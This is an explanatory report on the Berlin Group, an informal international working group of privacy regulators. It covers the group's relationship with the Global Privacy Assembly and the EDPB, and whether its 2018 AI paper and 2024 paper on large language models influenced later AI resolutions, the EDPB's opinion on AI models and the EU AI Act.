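# The Berlin Group's relations with the Global Privacy Assembly, the European Data Protection Board and AI regulation

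## What is the Berlin Group, and what powers does it have?

The Berlin Group is an informal international body of privacy regulators and outside experts that publishes advice on new technologies. Its formal name is the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology (IWGDPT). The group started with telecommunications, turned to the internet in the 1990s, and has more recently taken up artificial intelligence, publishing a paper on it in 2018 and another in 2024 on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. The group has no legal powers, but most of its active participants work for regulators that do. Many of those regulators also belong to one or both of two better-known bodies: the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), the worldwide assembly of privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure that EU privacy law is applied consistently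 across countries.

The group shares members with the GPA and the EDPB, so its AI papers could have influenced those bodies or the EU's AI Act, but the overlap also makes any influence hard to demonstrate. Shared membership seems to have made the group's own status unclear as well. One national regulator describes it as operating within the Assembly's forerunner, while the Assembly's minutes suggest otherwise.

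### Origins, name and chair

A data protection authority (DPA) is a public regulator that supervises how organisations use personal data. Powers differ between countries, but a typical DPA can investigate complaints, order an organisation to change its practices and, in many places, fine it. The membership criteria in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) are a fair working definition. They require an applicant to be a public entity with a basis in law, to have the supervision of privacy legislation among its principal tasks, and to have appropriate legal powers and independence. Some countries have several such authorities, including Germany, which has a federal commissioner (the BfDI) and further authorities in its states, one of which is the city of Berlin.

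Berlin's commissioner started the group in 1983. According to the Berlin Group's *Report from International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications* (2017), this happened "in the framework of" the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, now the GPA. The participants wanted to exchange experience fairly informally and to publish any common points of view. The group's subjects have ranged widely since, and in the year before that report it adopted papers on biometric logins, e-learning platforms and international principles for intelligence gathering.

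The group took its present name in 2019, when it replaced "Telecommunications" with "Technology". This kept the initials, so older papers remained easy to find. The chair reported the change to the commissioners in the Berlin Group's *Report to the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2019), but did not tie the decision to a particular day. The group most likely made it at its meeting in Brussels on 10–11 October 2019. The report's header is dated 8 October, but the text treats that meeting as past, so the header does not help date the decision. The GPA still uses the old name on its website.

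According to the BfDI's *Berlin Group* page, the chair passed from Berlin's commissioner to the BfDI, then Ulrich Kelber, in March 2021. The secretariat is now at the BfDI in Bonn.

### Who takes part, and how a paper comes about

The Berlin Group seems to have had no precise rule about who could attend until 2019, when it agreed on four categories of participants: DPAs, civil society organisations with a focus on privacy, scientists in the field, and international organisations active mainly in human rights. The BfDI also counts government agencies among the participants, as the group itself did in 2017, so the group may not apply the categories strictly. Neither the 2019 categories nor the BfDI's list includes companies.

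The group meets twice a year, and a different authority hosts each meeting. More than 50 members attended the 72nd meeting, in Ottawa in December 2023. The Polish DPA, UODO, hosted the 77th in Warsaw on 24–25 June 2026. UODO (2026) reported that the agenda included cloud services, digital identity and the use of AI in the courts.

Members first agree on a topic for a working paper. In Warsaw, for example, they listed deepfakes, AI agents, age verification, smart glasses and the use of AI to monitor employees as priorities. One authority then writes a draft, either alone or with a small team that it leads. New Zealand's regulator introduced the draft on data portability (the ability to move one's data between services), and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the DPA for the EU's own institutions, led the team on central bank digital currencies. Members discuss the draft at one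 or more half-yearly meetings until they are ready to support it.

The group's papers can take a long time to finish. In October 2019 the chair expected the data portability paper to be ready for adoption at the next meeting, due in March 2020. The Global Privacy Assembly's guide to regulators' networks, *Privacy and data protection networks* (2021), compiled in May 2021, still described the paper as under development.

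After members support a paper at a meeting, a written procedure formalises its adoption, but the group uses the word "adopted" loosely. In the BfDI's *Joint statement on Berlin Group* (2024), issued with Canada's privacy commissioner after the Ottawa meeting, Kelber announced that the group had adopted the paper on digital currencies. Later in the statement, the two commissioners explained that members had supported the paper and that the written procedure to formalise its adoption was still to come. The adoption date on a Berlin Group paper can therefore be the date of the meeting at which members agreed to it, rather than the date the text became final.

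The LLM paper went through the same steps faster. The members discussed an early version in Ottawa on 7–8 December 2023 and put it on a "fast track" because the subject was urgent. They aimed to have it ready for adoption at the next meeting, which they did. The Berlin Group's *Working Paper on Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) states in a first-page footnote that it was adopted after a final discussion at the 73rd meeting on 18–19 June 2024, then went through the written procedure, and was published on 6 December 2024. UODO's list of the group's *Documents* puts the paper under 27 December, but the 6 December date is more reliable because it appears on the paper's cover.

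The paper took a year from its discussion in Ottawa to publication, and almost half of that year came after adoption. It was edited in those months, since it cites the EU AI Act by its official number, 2024/1689, under which the EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, more than three weeks after the June meeting. How much else changed is unknown. The delay complicates any claim about who influenced whom, because the regulators in the group knew the substance of the paper by June at the latest, while the public could read it only in December. Another body could have drawn on the paper in a text it issued in the autumn of 2024 without being able to cite it. A resemblance between the two texts might also come only from the same people working on both.

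### What force the papers have

The Berlin Group cannot open an investigation, hear a complaint, issue an order or impose a fine. Its papers do not bind companies, governments or its own participants. The disclaimer in the LLM paper states that the paper is not legal advice and that its views need not "reflect the official policy or position of individual IWGDPT members". A DPA that helped to write a recommendation can therefore take a different position in its own cases.

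Instead, the group's participants can use and share its papers in their own countries. In the 2019 report, the chair asked all DPAs to use the papers themselves and to send them to ministries and industry associations.

The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) is more formal than the Berlin Group but not much more powerful. It first met in 1979 and has more than 130 member authorities, by its own count. It has no legal status, and its members state in its rules that they see no compelling short-term need for one. A proposed resolution needs a sponsor and at least four co-sponsors, who should come from different regions and legal traditions as far as possible, and the sponsors must normally submit it eight weeks ahead. Members then decide on it in the closed session, the part of the annual meeting open only to members and accredited observers. They seek consensus and otherwise go by a majority of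 votes cast, with one vote per country. A GPA resolution therefore has a collective endorsement that a Berlin Group paper lacks, but it creates no legal duty, and the rules only encourage members to report what they have done in response.

The EDPB, by contrast, is an EU body with legal personality, established by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It is made up of the national DPAs and the EDPS. Most of its output is guidance, which is influential because the authorities that agree on it also enforce the law. The EDPB can also settle disputes between national DPAs over certain cross-border cases with decisions that bind them.

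| | Berlin Group | GPA | EDPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | DPAs, government agencies, international organisations, NGOs, researchers | More than 130 accredited DPAs | National DPAs and the EDPS |
| Legal basis | None; an informal group | Its own rules; no legal status | The GDPR |
| Output | Working papers | Resolutions, declarations, joint statements | Guidelines, opinions, some binding decisions |
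| Binding force | None, even on participants | None in law | Guidance: none in itself. Dispute decisions: binding on the DPAs concerned |

The EDPS is a member of the EDPB and also takes part in the Berlin Group and the GPA. It is itself a regulator, with powers over the EU institutions, and now describes itself on the page for its *International Organisations Workshop 2026* as the EU's independent data protection and AI authority. It has led drafting in the Berlin Group, and it hosted the group's 74th meeting in Brussels in November 2024, as UODO's *The President of the Polish SA at the 74th meeting* (2024) reports. Its head co-chaired the GPA's working group on AI in 2020.

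### Is the group part of the Global Privacy Assembly?

The Berlin Group does not appear to be part of the Global Privacy Assembly. Under its rules, the Assembly consists of the closed session, an Executive Committee and working groups, so the Berlin Group could belong to it only as a working group. The Assembly lists eleven current working groups, including the one on ethics and data protection in AI, and the Berlin Group is not among them. The Assembly's working groups consist of member authorities, with observers joining by invitation, and take their mandate from the closed session, whereas the Berlin Group gives NGOs and academics a place in their own right and chooses its own topics.

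The most direct evidence is in the Global Privacy Assembly's (2021) minutes of its October 2020 session. The members voted to adopt nine working-group reports. The chair then presented the Berlin Group's report "for information only", labelled "non-GPA Working Group", and noted the good cooperation between the two bodies.

The group is not an accredited observer either. The Global Privacy Assembly's list shows that the EDPB has had that status since 2019, but it does not include the Berlin Group. The group is also missing from the list of former observers, although the Assembly warns that its records from before 2015 are incomplete. The Assembly calls the group a "specialised network". Its *Specialised networks* lists the group alongside bodies such as an international network against spam and notes its "long and productive association" with the GPA. This describes a relationship but confers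 no status. The Assembly's *Member Welcome Kit* (2021) cautions new members against assuming an established relationship with every such network.

Some regulators describe the tie differently. The CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, places the group "within" the international conference in *International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications*. That page still lists Berlin's commissioner as chair, so at best it describes the position before March 2021. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *International and European bodies and working groups* says the group was established as part of the conference. That claim is about 1983 and could well be right.

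The Berlin Group's early relationship with the conference is unclear. The conference began to adopt resolutions routinely only in 2003, and its rules date from 2011, so in 1983 it had few of the procedures that now give a working group its mandate. The Global Privacy Assembly's archive, *Working Group Reports*, lists a report from a "Working Group on Telecommunications and Media" at the 1993 conference in Manchester. As late as 2019, the Berlin Group's letterhead gave its purpose as improving privacy "in telecommunications and media". These may be the same body, in which case the conference once treated the group as its own and later stopped doing so. But the matching wording is weak evidence, and the archive lists no later report under either name.

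The group has worked more closely with the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) than its formal position suggests. In an older version of its page on networks, still online in July 2025, the GPA said that the group's chair usually reported to the closed session and that GPA authorities received draft working papers for comment. It also said that the issues the group studied had often "inspired and informed" GPA resolutions, but did not name any. The current version omits all three statements. This is weak evidence that the practices have ended, because the GPA evidently does not keep the entry up to date. Both versions still list Berlin's commissioner as the group's leader, years after the chair moved to the BfDI.

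The two bodies have also shared leaders. Kelber won a seat on the GPA's Executive Committee in October 2020, became head of the Berlin Group five months later, and by November 2021 was also chairing the GPA's panel of outside experts. For a time, this gave the group an advocate in the Assembly's leadership, but Kelber held the committee seat as Germany's commissioner, and the group itself had no vote.

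## Did its papers shape the Global Privacy Assembly's AI resolutions?

The Berlin Group's papers contributed to some of the Assembly's resolutions, but the clear cases date from before either body wrote about AI. When the group adopted its AI papers in 2018 and 2024, the Assembly already had its own text on the subject, which the group cited. The Assembly passed two more AI resolutions in 2025, and neither refers to the group.

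### Earlier resolutions on other technologies

The best-documented case is social networks. At a meeting in Rome in March 2008, the group produced its *Report and Guidance on Privacy in Social Network Services*, known as the Rome Memorandum. Seven months later Alexander Dix, Berlin's data protection commissioner and the group's chair, proposed a resolution on the same subject to the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners in Strasbourg. In the resolution, *Entschließung zum Datenschutz in Sozialen Netzwerkdiensten* (2008), the commissioners described risks such as identity fraud and noted that the Rome Memorandum and a paper by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had already analysed them. They asked providers to adopt privacy-friendly default settings, let users go by a pseudonym, and keep search engines from indexing profiles without the user's consent.

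The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners closely linked the group's report and the resolution. Its minutes, the *Closed Session Overview* (2008), list both under a single agenda item, and Dix presented both. Peter Schaar, Germany's federal commissioner, said that most of the group's many contributions had led to resolutions. He was thanking Dix and gave no examples, so he probably had not counted. José Luis Piñar Mañas wrote in a commentary that the resolution follows the Rome Memorandum's guidelines. The commissioners credited the memorandum only with the analysis of risks, but Piñar Mañas is probably right, since the group's chair proposed the resolution.

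Four years later the commissioners were more guarded. In the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Resolution on Cloud Computing* (2012), they named the Berlin Group as one of the bodies looking at the subject and cited its Sopot Memorandum of April 2012 in a footnote, but they welcomed such work "without endorsing any particular group's analysis". They still seem to have borrowed from the memorandum. They said they aimed, among other things, to improve accountability and governance and to "help reduce risks associated with the use of cloud computing services". *International DPA Working Group Publishes Working Paper on Privacy Issues*, by the law firm Hunton, describes the memorandum's aims in almost the same words, and that wording most likely comes from the memorandum itself.

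The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Resolution Big Data* (2014) repeats the commissioners' 2012 sentence about the group almost unchanged. It omits the earlier disclaimer but cites no particular paper. The commissioners probably had in mind an 18-page paper that the group had adopted earlier that year. John Edwards's *Big Data, Key Challenges* (2015) says the conference adopted its resolution "having received the benefit of the Berlin Group analysis". As New Zealand's privacy commissioner and chair of the conference's executive committee, Edwards was well placed to know. The two texts overlap on consent, anonymisation, transparency and privacy by design (building privacy protection into a system from the start), though privacy regulators might well have recommended all of these anyway.

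Web tracking is the exception, because the German version of the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' resolution, *Entschließung zu Web Tracking und Datenschutz* (2013), does not name the group. The group was scheduled to report to the same conference on the morning of 24 September, according to a draft agenda from the Global Privacy Assembly (2013). The commissioners may have drawn on its work without acknowledging it, but nothing in the resolution shows that they did.

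Three of these four resolutions mention the group, so the conference was evidently willing to acknowledge it. This makes the group's absence from the later AI texts somewhat more significant.

### The 2018 declaration and the group's first AI paper

The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners adopted its *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The French, Italian and EU data protection authorities wrote it, and 14 others co-sponsored it. The declaration refers to a discussion of AI at the conference's earlier meeting in Marrakesh but does not mention the Berlin Group. The commissioners endorsed six principles and created a permanent working group on AI, the AIWG, to promote them and develop further guidance. They told the AIWG to take account of the conference's other working groups. The Berlin Group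 does not appear to have been one of these, so the instruction gave its papers no formal route into the AIWG's work.

The Berlin Group adopted its own paper five weeks later, in Queenstown, New Zealand, on 29–30 November. The *Working Paper on Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications, 2018) lists the declaration's six principles in paragraph 51, attributes them to the conference and cites the declaration in a footnote. It then summarises the declaration's explanation of each principle, usually adding its own advice.

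| Principle | What the declaration asks for | What the group added |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and respect for human rights | Uses of data compatible with the original purpose; attention to effects on groups and society | Little beyond a paraphrase |
| Accountability and vigilance | Audits, continuous monitoring, impact assessments | A clear division of responsibilities between an organisation and its AI supplier |
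| Transparency and intelligibility | Research on explainable AI; telling people when they are dealing with an AI system | Specific techniques for explaining individual decisions |
| Privacy by design and by default | Protective measures from the design stage onwards | Independent ethics review and extensive testing |
| Empowerment of individuals | Respect for rights such as access, objection and erasure | Telling people which factors most influenced a decision about them |
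| Reduction of unlawful bias and discrimination | Research on bias; accurate and complete data | Steps to ensure the quality of training data at every stage of a system's life |

The two texts also share wording that the group did not attribute. Paragraph 27 of the group's paper contains a 31-word sentence that matches a passage in the declaration's preamble, except that "which" has become "that". Both begin with "some data sets used to train machine learning-based and artificial intelligence systems" and warn that bias in such data can lead to unfair decisions. Paragraph 3, on how much data machine learning needs, is close to the preamble but not identical.

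Matching words alone cannot show who copied whom. The declaration has the earlier date, and the group cited it elsewhere in the same paper, so the group probably took the sentence from it. But the sentence could also have entered the declaration from an earlier draft of the group's paper. Such a draft very likely existed by October, because the group could hardly have written 87 paragraphs, many of them technical, in five weeks. The EDPS, which wrote the declaration with two others, takes part in the group and might have seen the draft.

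The paper's structure suggests that the group added the declaration to a text it already had. Near the beginning, the paper excludes ethical questions from its scope, yet the part after the declaration calls for ethics by design. However, the paper gives only the date of the Queenstown meeting and does not mention any earlier discussion. The group may have supplied the declaration's wording, but confirming this would require a dated draft from before October 2018, which is lacking.

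The paper's original content is mostly technical. It explains how the main kinds of machine learning work, and why a person can follow the steps of a simple decision tree but not those of a large neural network. For opaque systems, it suggests techniques such as the counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have produced a different result. A rejected loan applicant might learn, for example, that a somewhat higher income would have been enough. This gives the applicant something to contest or improve without requiring the lender to disclose how the system works internally.

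The group also urged developers to train their systems on less personal data and described several ways to do so. In federated learning, for instance, each phone improves a copy of the model using its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which averages the changes from many phones and distributes the improved model. The users' data never leave their devices. The group advised companies that supply AI systems to open them to outside testing. It advised organisations that buy them to put their privacy requirements in writing and have a person review automated decisions that someone challenges. It advised DPAs to acquire technical expertise, audit AI systems and share the results with other regulators.

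The group was much stricter on bias than the conference. The commissioners had called for efforts to reduce and mitigate unlawful bias, but the group wrote that AI systems should not be developed in fields that lack unbiased data. Taken literally, this would rule out a great many systems, since the group also thought that even carefully selected data would reflect society's biases. It also noted that no system can satisfy every mathematical measure of fairness at once.

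### The 2023 resolution and the paper on language models

The Assembly again acted before the Berlin Group on generative AI. It adopted its *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2023, seven weeks before the Berlin Group discussed an early version of its LLM paper in Ottawa. The EDPS sponsored the resolution, with 19 co-sponsors. The text does not name its drafters, but it most likely came from the AIWG, since the EDPS runs that group's secretariat and the Assembly gave the group the follow-up work. The sponsors cited a June 2023 statement by the G7 countries' privacy regulators, the 2018 declaration and another Assembly resolution. They did not cite the Berlin Group, whose first AI paper was by then almost five years old.

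The preface to the Berlin Group's LLM paper lists the resolution among the initiatives that "form the backdrop of this paper". The paper also cites a statement by the Assembly's working group on enforcement to support the point that privacy law in most countries still applies to personal data that anyone can find online.

The resolution has nine principles: lawful basis, purpose limitation, data minimisation (using no more personal data than necessary), accuracy, transparency, security, privacy by design and by default, the rights of the people concerned, and accountability. The LLM paper lists the same principles, except for privacy by design, in a different order. This overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, because most of these principles are already in the GDPR and similar laws. The wording is better evidence. The Assembly asked for information on "how, when, and why personal data is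 collected and used" in training, and the group repeated the request word for word, adding only "what" at the start. Since the Assembly's text came first, the group probably worked from it.

The Assembly treated privacy by design largely as a duty to assess a system's effects on privacy at every stage of its life. The Berlin Group did not make privacy by design a separate principle, but it wrote a long section on technical measures developers could use to build privacy protection into their systems.

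One of these measures is data curation, or care over what goes into the training set. The Berlin Group distinguished public data, which people release for wide use, from data that the public can merely access. Government datasets and Wikipedia articles are public in this sense. Social media posts and product reviews may not be, because people often write them for a particular setting. Developers can also use software to find and remove sensitive details, but this is difficult to do well because a string of 16 digits, for example, may be a credit card number or mean nothing. Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise the repeated passages, but the group cited research in which other, previously safe passages then became vulnerable.

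Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Suppose that a developer applies a training procedure *A*, which involves some randomness, to two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in exactly one record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times P[A(D') \in S]$$

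When ε is close to zero, the two probabilities are almost equal, so someone examining the finished model can learn very little about whether a particular record was in the data. For language models, developers usually achieve this by adding random noise to the gradients, which determine how the model changes during training.

The group considered differential privacy the only approach with provable guarantees, but acknowledged its drawbacks. The noise it adds can make a model perform worse, training may cost more, and developers who do not fully understand the method may have a false sense of privacy. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover everything one person wrote on the web often cannot tell which passages have the same author. Some developers train a model on web text first and apply differential privacy only when they later adapt it with private data. The group objected that this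 leaves the people in the web text unprotected.

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it no longer reflects particular training data, without retraining it from scratch. It is relevant to the right to erasure, which the Assembly affirmed in its resolution without explaining how a developer could remove one person's data from a trained model.

The paper is mainly useful as a technical companion to the resolution, which is more demanding than the paper's privacy principles in some respects. For example, the Assembly wanted developers to complete an impact assessment before training a system on personal data, and to admit outside auditors. It also told them not to build generative AI with considerable potential to cause unfair or discriminatory treatment. The group's 2018 paper had a comparable ban, but it was based on a lack of unbiased data rather than a system's likely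 effect.

The AIWG knew about the paper before its publication. In 2024 it asked its members about their work on generative AI, particularly how they were implementing the 2023 resolution. The Global Privacy Assembly's resulting *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* lists the LLM paper under Canada's guidance, because Canada's privacy commissioner had led the drafting. This is only a survey entry, and the AIWG did not discuss or endorse the paper's analysis. If anything, the entry suggests that the resolution influenced the paper, since the survey was about what members had done with the resolution.

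### The 2025 resolutions

The Assembly's two AI resolutions of September 2025 are a better test of the group's influence, because the LLM paper had then been public for nine months. The closer in subject is the *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which Australia's regulator submitted and which deals with the data used to train AI models. Much of it resembles the LLM paper. The sponsors listed eight principles, as the group had, though only because they combined accountability with privacy by design. They also warned that personal data is not lawful to use just because it is publicly available, and that developers should guard against attempts to extract personal data from trained models. But the Assembly had made both of these points in its 2023 resolution, so the sponsors did not need the paper for them. They did not name the group.

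The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) does not mention it either. Canada's privacy commissioner led the drafting of the LLM paper and, within about a year, submitted this resolution on behalf of the AIWG, but the two texts cover quite different subjects. The resolution concerns the people who supervise decisions made with AI. It recommends that organisations give them enough time, training and independence to disagree with the system, and suggests testing them with deliberately incorrect decisions. The group's 2018 paper had asked for human evaluation when a person challenges an automated decision. The resolution treats such reviews as only one part of oversight, and traces its ideas to the Assembly's own texts of 2018, 2020 and 2023.

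The resolutions may omit the Berlin Group's papers because the Assembly has had its own AI specialists since 2018 and no longer needs the group's preparatory work. A general reluctance to cite outside work does not explain the omissions. The sponsors cited a 2024 statement by the G7 privacy regulators and the Council of Europe's convention on AI in the resolution on training data, and the AI recommendation of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in the resolution on human oversight. A working paper from an informal group may have too little authority to be cited alongside these, but this explanation is less likely because the conference cited the group in 2012. The drafters may still have read the group's papers, but the resolutions contain no evidence of it.

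The Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the AIWG's account of its own work, does not mention the Berlin Group either. It lists 38 member authorities and seven observers, including the OECD and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The BfDI, which chairs the Berlin Group, is a member in its own right, but the group itself has no seat. The AIWG also contacted the Assembly's other working groups to look for common ground in their plans. It intends to compile a list of AI guidance issued by DPAs and update it twice a year. The LLM paper could appear on that list as the work of a member authority, as it did in the 2024 survey.

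The Assembly holds its next annual meeting on 7–11 December 2026, so the results are not yet known.

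## Has its work reached the EDPB's AI guidance or the EU AI Act?

There is little evidence that the Berlin Group's work reached the EDPB, though it may well have done so informally, since the two share members. The EDPB's main opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), does not cite the group. The LLM paper came too late to shape the EU AI Act. The 2018 paper came early enough, but it is unclear whether the Act's drafters used it.

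### How the two bodies are connected

The German and Polish authorities and the EDPS take part in the group, and the EDPB's minutes, *106th Plenary meeting* (2025), list all three as attending its June 2025 plenary. The minutes name authorities rather than people, so they do not show whether the same officials go to both bodies.

The EDPS (2025) named the group in its 2024 annual report as one of the international forums where it uses its influence. The EDPS was then following machine unlearning and on-device AI, both of which the LLM paper covers. The report is better evidence that the EDPS influenced the group than that the group influenced anyone else.

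The BfDI, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, chairs the Berlin Group, so it was well placed to carry the group's ideas to the EDPB. In September 2024 the EDPB's chair welcomed the new commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider (EDPB, 2024), and its secretariat sent members the request that led to the opinion on AI models. The BfDI knew the substance of the LLM paper by then, but it is unknown whether the BfDI raised it in the discussion.

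No formal link is apparent. The minutes of the EDPB's plenaries in June 2025, May 2026 (EDPB, 2026) and June 2026 (EDPB, *Final Minutes 121st meeting*, 2026) do not mention the group. The last omission is the most noticeable. At that meeting, the Swedish authority reported on a gathering of Nordic regulators, and Croatia's commissioner invited everyone to a Central and Eastern European meeting that the Polish authority was helping to organise. The minutes do not mention that the Polish authority was also due to host the Berlin Group in Warsaw about two weeks later. Still, three plenaries are a small sample, and the group's work could come up in the expert subgroups that prepare the EDPB's texts.

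Confidentiality may also limit the exchange. In May 2026 the EDPB's chair stressed that members should not disclose ongoing work to external stakeholders. The chair was responding to reports of bilateral meetings with an outside party, but the same caution would presumably apply in the Berlin Group, which includes NGOs and academics.

In the documented citations, the Berlin Group refers to the EDPB or its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, rather than the other way round. In its 2018 paper, the group cited a 2014 Working Party opinion on anonymisation to support the point that there are many ways to identify a person. In the preface to its LLM paper, the group mentioned the taskforce that the EDPB announced in April 2023 to coordinate national regulators' response to ChatGPT, but only as background and without discussing the taskforce's findings.

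The taskforce adopted a report on 23 May 2024, four weeks before the group agreed on its paper. The taskforce wrote that even if anyone can find sensitive information online, the person it concerns has not necessarily chosen to make it public. This resembles the group's distinction between public and merely accessible data. But the taskforce was interpreting an exception in the GDPR, while the group was advising developers on which sources to use. Privacy regulators could easily have reached both conclusions independently.

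### When is a trained model anonymous?

Ireland's data protection authority requested the opinion on 4 September 2024, and the EDPB adopted it on 17 December. One question was whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous after training. The answer matters because the GDPR covers only personal data. If a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, although regulators can still act against the training. If personal data remains in the model, regulators may be able to order the company to erase the model itself.

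Training a language model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model does not usually contain records that someone could look up, but the EDPB concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. It therefore said that such models are not always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case whether a model is.

Some models fail at once because their purpose is to provide personal data from their training, such as a model that imitates a particular person's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

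- that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. These depend on the cost and time involved, the available technology, and any other information that could help. Regulators should also apply the criteria in the 2014 opinion, which are whether it is possible to single out a person, link data about them or infer something new. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough assessment of the risks. The level of testing can depend on who has access, so a regulator might expect more testing of a publicly available model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

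The developer has to provide the evidence, which can include audits, records of how it chose and filtered its data, and the results of simulated attacks. In a membership inference attack, for example, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Good results show only that the model resists the attacks tested. Filters on a model's answers may reduce leaks through queries without stopping someone with direct access to the model. If a regulator cannot confirm that the developer's measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

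The Berlin Group treated memorised data mainly as a practical problem. It advised developers to handle a model with the same care as the data used to train it, and cited tests in which researchers used tricks to extract that data from models. It also warned that correcting the data after training might not be enough. For example, if a training text falsely accuses a professor of harassing students, the model may still connect the professor with harassment after the developer deletes the text, and even extensive retraining may not remove the connection completely.

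The Berlin Group and the EDPB agree that models can retain personal data, and both were concerned about false information as well as true. But in its discussion of memorisation, the group did not say how small the risk must be before a model counts as anonymous. That threshold is central to the EDPB's answer and probably did not come from the group, since the EDPB took the term "insignificant" from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The group's advice is also stricter in one respect, because it applies to every model, whereas the EDPB lets developers show that a model is anonymous.

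### Similar advice without a citation

The two texts recommend many of the same safeguards. The EDPB treats some of them as evidence of anonymity and others as ways for a developer to justify using personal data.

| Stage | Berlin Group's LLM paper | EDPB's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Use data whose authors would expect this use | Exclude inappropriate sources |
| Preparing data | Remove sensitive details or replace them, for example with a dummy address | Filter out irrelevant personal data; replace names and email addresses with fake ones |
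| Training | Differential privacy | Differential privacy; methods that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely |
| After training | Machine unlearning | Output filters; techniques to remove or suppress personal data |

The two texts present the measures in a similar order, but both follow the steps of building a model, and their wording is not close. They also share several sources, including a 2018 article by Michael Veale and colleagues on attacks that recover training data and a 2021 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on extracting text from language models. Specialists would be likely to cite these well-known works anyway, and the group had already cited the Veale article in 2018.

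The two bodies differed more on scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. The Berlin Group reported the Dutch regulator's view of May 2024 that scraping almost always breaches the GDPR and that a purely commercial interest cannot justify it. On 4 October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful. The EDPB cited this judgment and gave developing a chatbot as an example of an interest that may be legitimate. A developer would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The Berlin Group's paper appeared two months after the judgment and still included the Dutch view.

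None of the opinion's 92 footnotes cites the Berlin Group. This is weaker evidence that the group had no influence than it would be if the LLM paper had been available for longer. The group published it only eleven days before the EDPB adopted the opinion, and it was not yet public in mid-November, when the EDPB's drafters were still adding sources. But the 2018 paper, which discusses how AI makes it harder to keep data anonymous, had been available for six years, so late publication does not explain its absence.

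### The EDPB's later guidance

In April 2025, some months after the LLM paper became public, the EDPB published a report on the privacy risks of language models. The report came from the EDPB's Support Pool of Experts, which commissions work from outside specialists. In June 2026 one EDPB member noted that people still mistake the pool's reports for the EDPB's own work. A citation of the paper in this report would therefore show that a specialist had found it useful, not that the EDPB had accepted its analysis.

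The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 are a more important test because its members adopted them. Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *EDPB Adopts Landmark Guidelines on Anonymization and Web Scraping for Generative AI* that the anonymisation guidelines are meant to replace the 2014 opinion and that both drafts were open for comment until 30 October. Iceland's Data Protection Authority explains in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) that the new anonymisation test still depends on whether someone could single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about a person.

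The EDPB debated the anonymisation draft in June 2026. Some members argued that a mistaken identification might still count as identification if it led someone to act against the wrong person. The Berlin Group had raised a related concern about false statements in the case of the professor, but the minutes do not connect the two.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) begins with the problem that people often don't know their data is being collected. The group made the same point in 2024, but so did the EDPB in its opinion. The similarity is therefore not evidence that the EDPB used the group's paper, since the point could have come from its own opinion. It is not yet known whether either draft or the 2025 report cites the group.

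### The AI Act

The dates rule out any influence of the published LLM paper on the Act as adopted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 November 2018 | The Berlin Group adopts its first AI paper |
| 19 February 2020 | The European Commission publishes its White Paper on AI |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 18 June 2021 | The EDPB and EDPS adopt Joint Opinion 5/2021 on the proposal |
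| 7–8 December 2023 | The Berlin Group discusses an early version of its LLM paper |
| 9 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a provisional agreement on the Act |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the Act |
| 18–19 June 2024 | The Berlin Group adopts the LLM paper at its meeting |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| 6 December 2024 | The Berlin Group publishes the LLM paper |

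Even the early version of the Berlin Group's paper came too late to have much influence on the EU AI Act, because the group discussed it just as negotiators were finishing the Act. If anything, the Act influenced the paper, which cites the adopted Act in its preface.

The 2018 paper is harder to rule out as an influence. It appeared more than two years before the Commission's proposal, and the EDPS, which takes part in the group, helped to write the joint opinion. The best evidence of influence would be a citation in the White Paper, the Commission's impact assessment, the joint opinion or Parliament's documents on the Act. It is an open question whether any of these cites the paper.

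A shared concern would not be enough to show that the Berlin Group's work influenced the EDPB. In the joint opinion, for example, the EDPB and EDPS called for a ban on using AI to recognise people's faces in public spaces. The Berlin Group had reported a campaign group's finding that London police's face recognition system was wrong 98% of the time at a 2017 carnival. But critics had publicised such failures widely, so the EDPB and EDPS could have known about them without the Berlin Group's paper.

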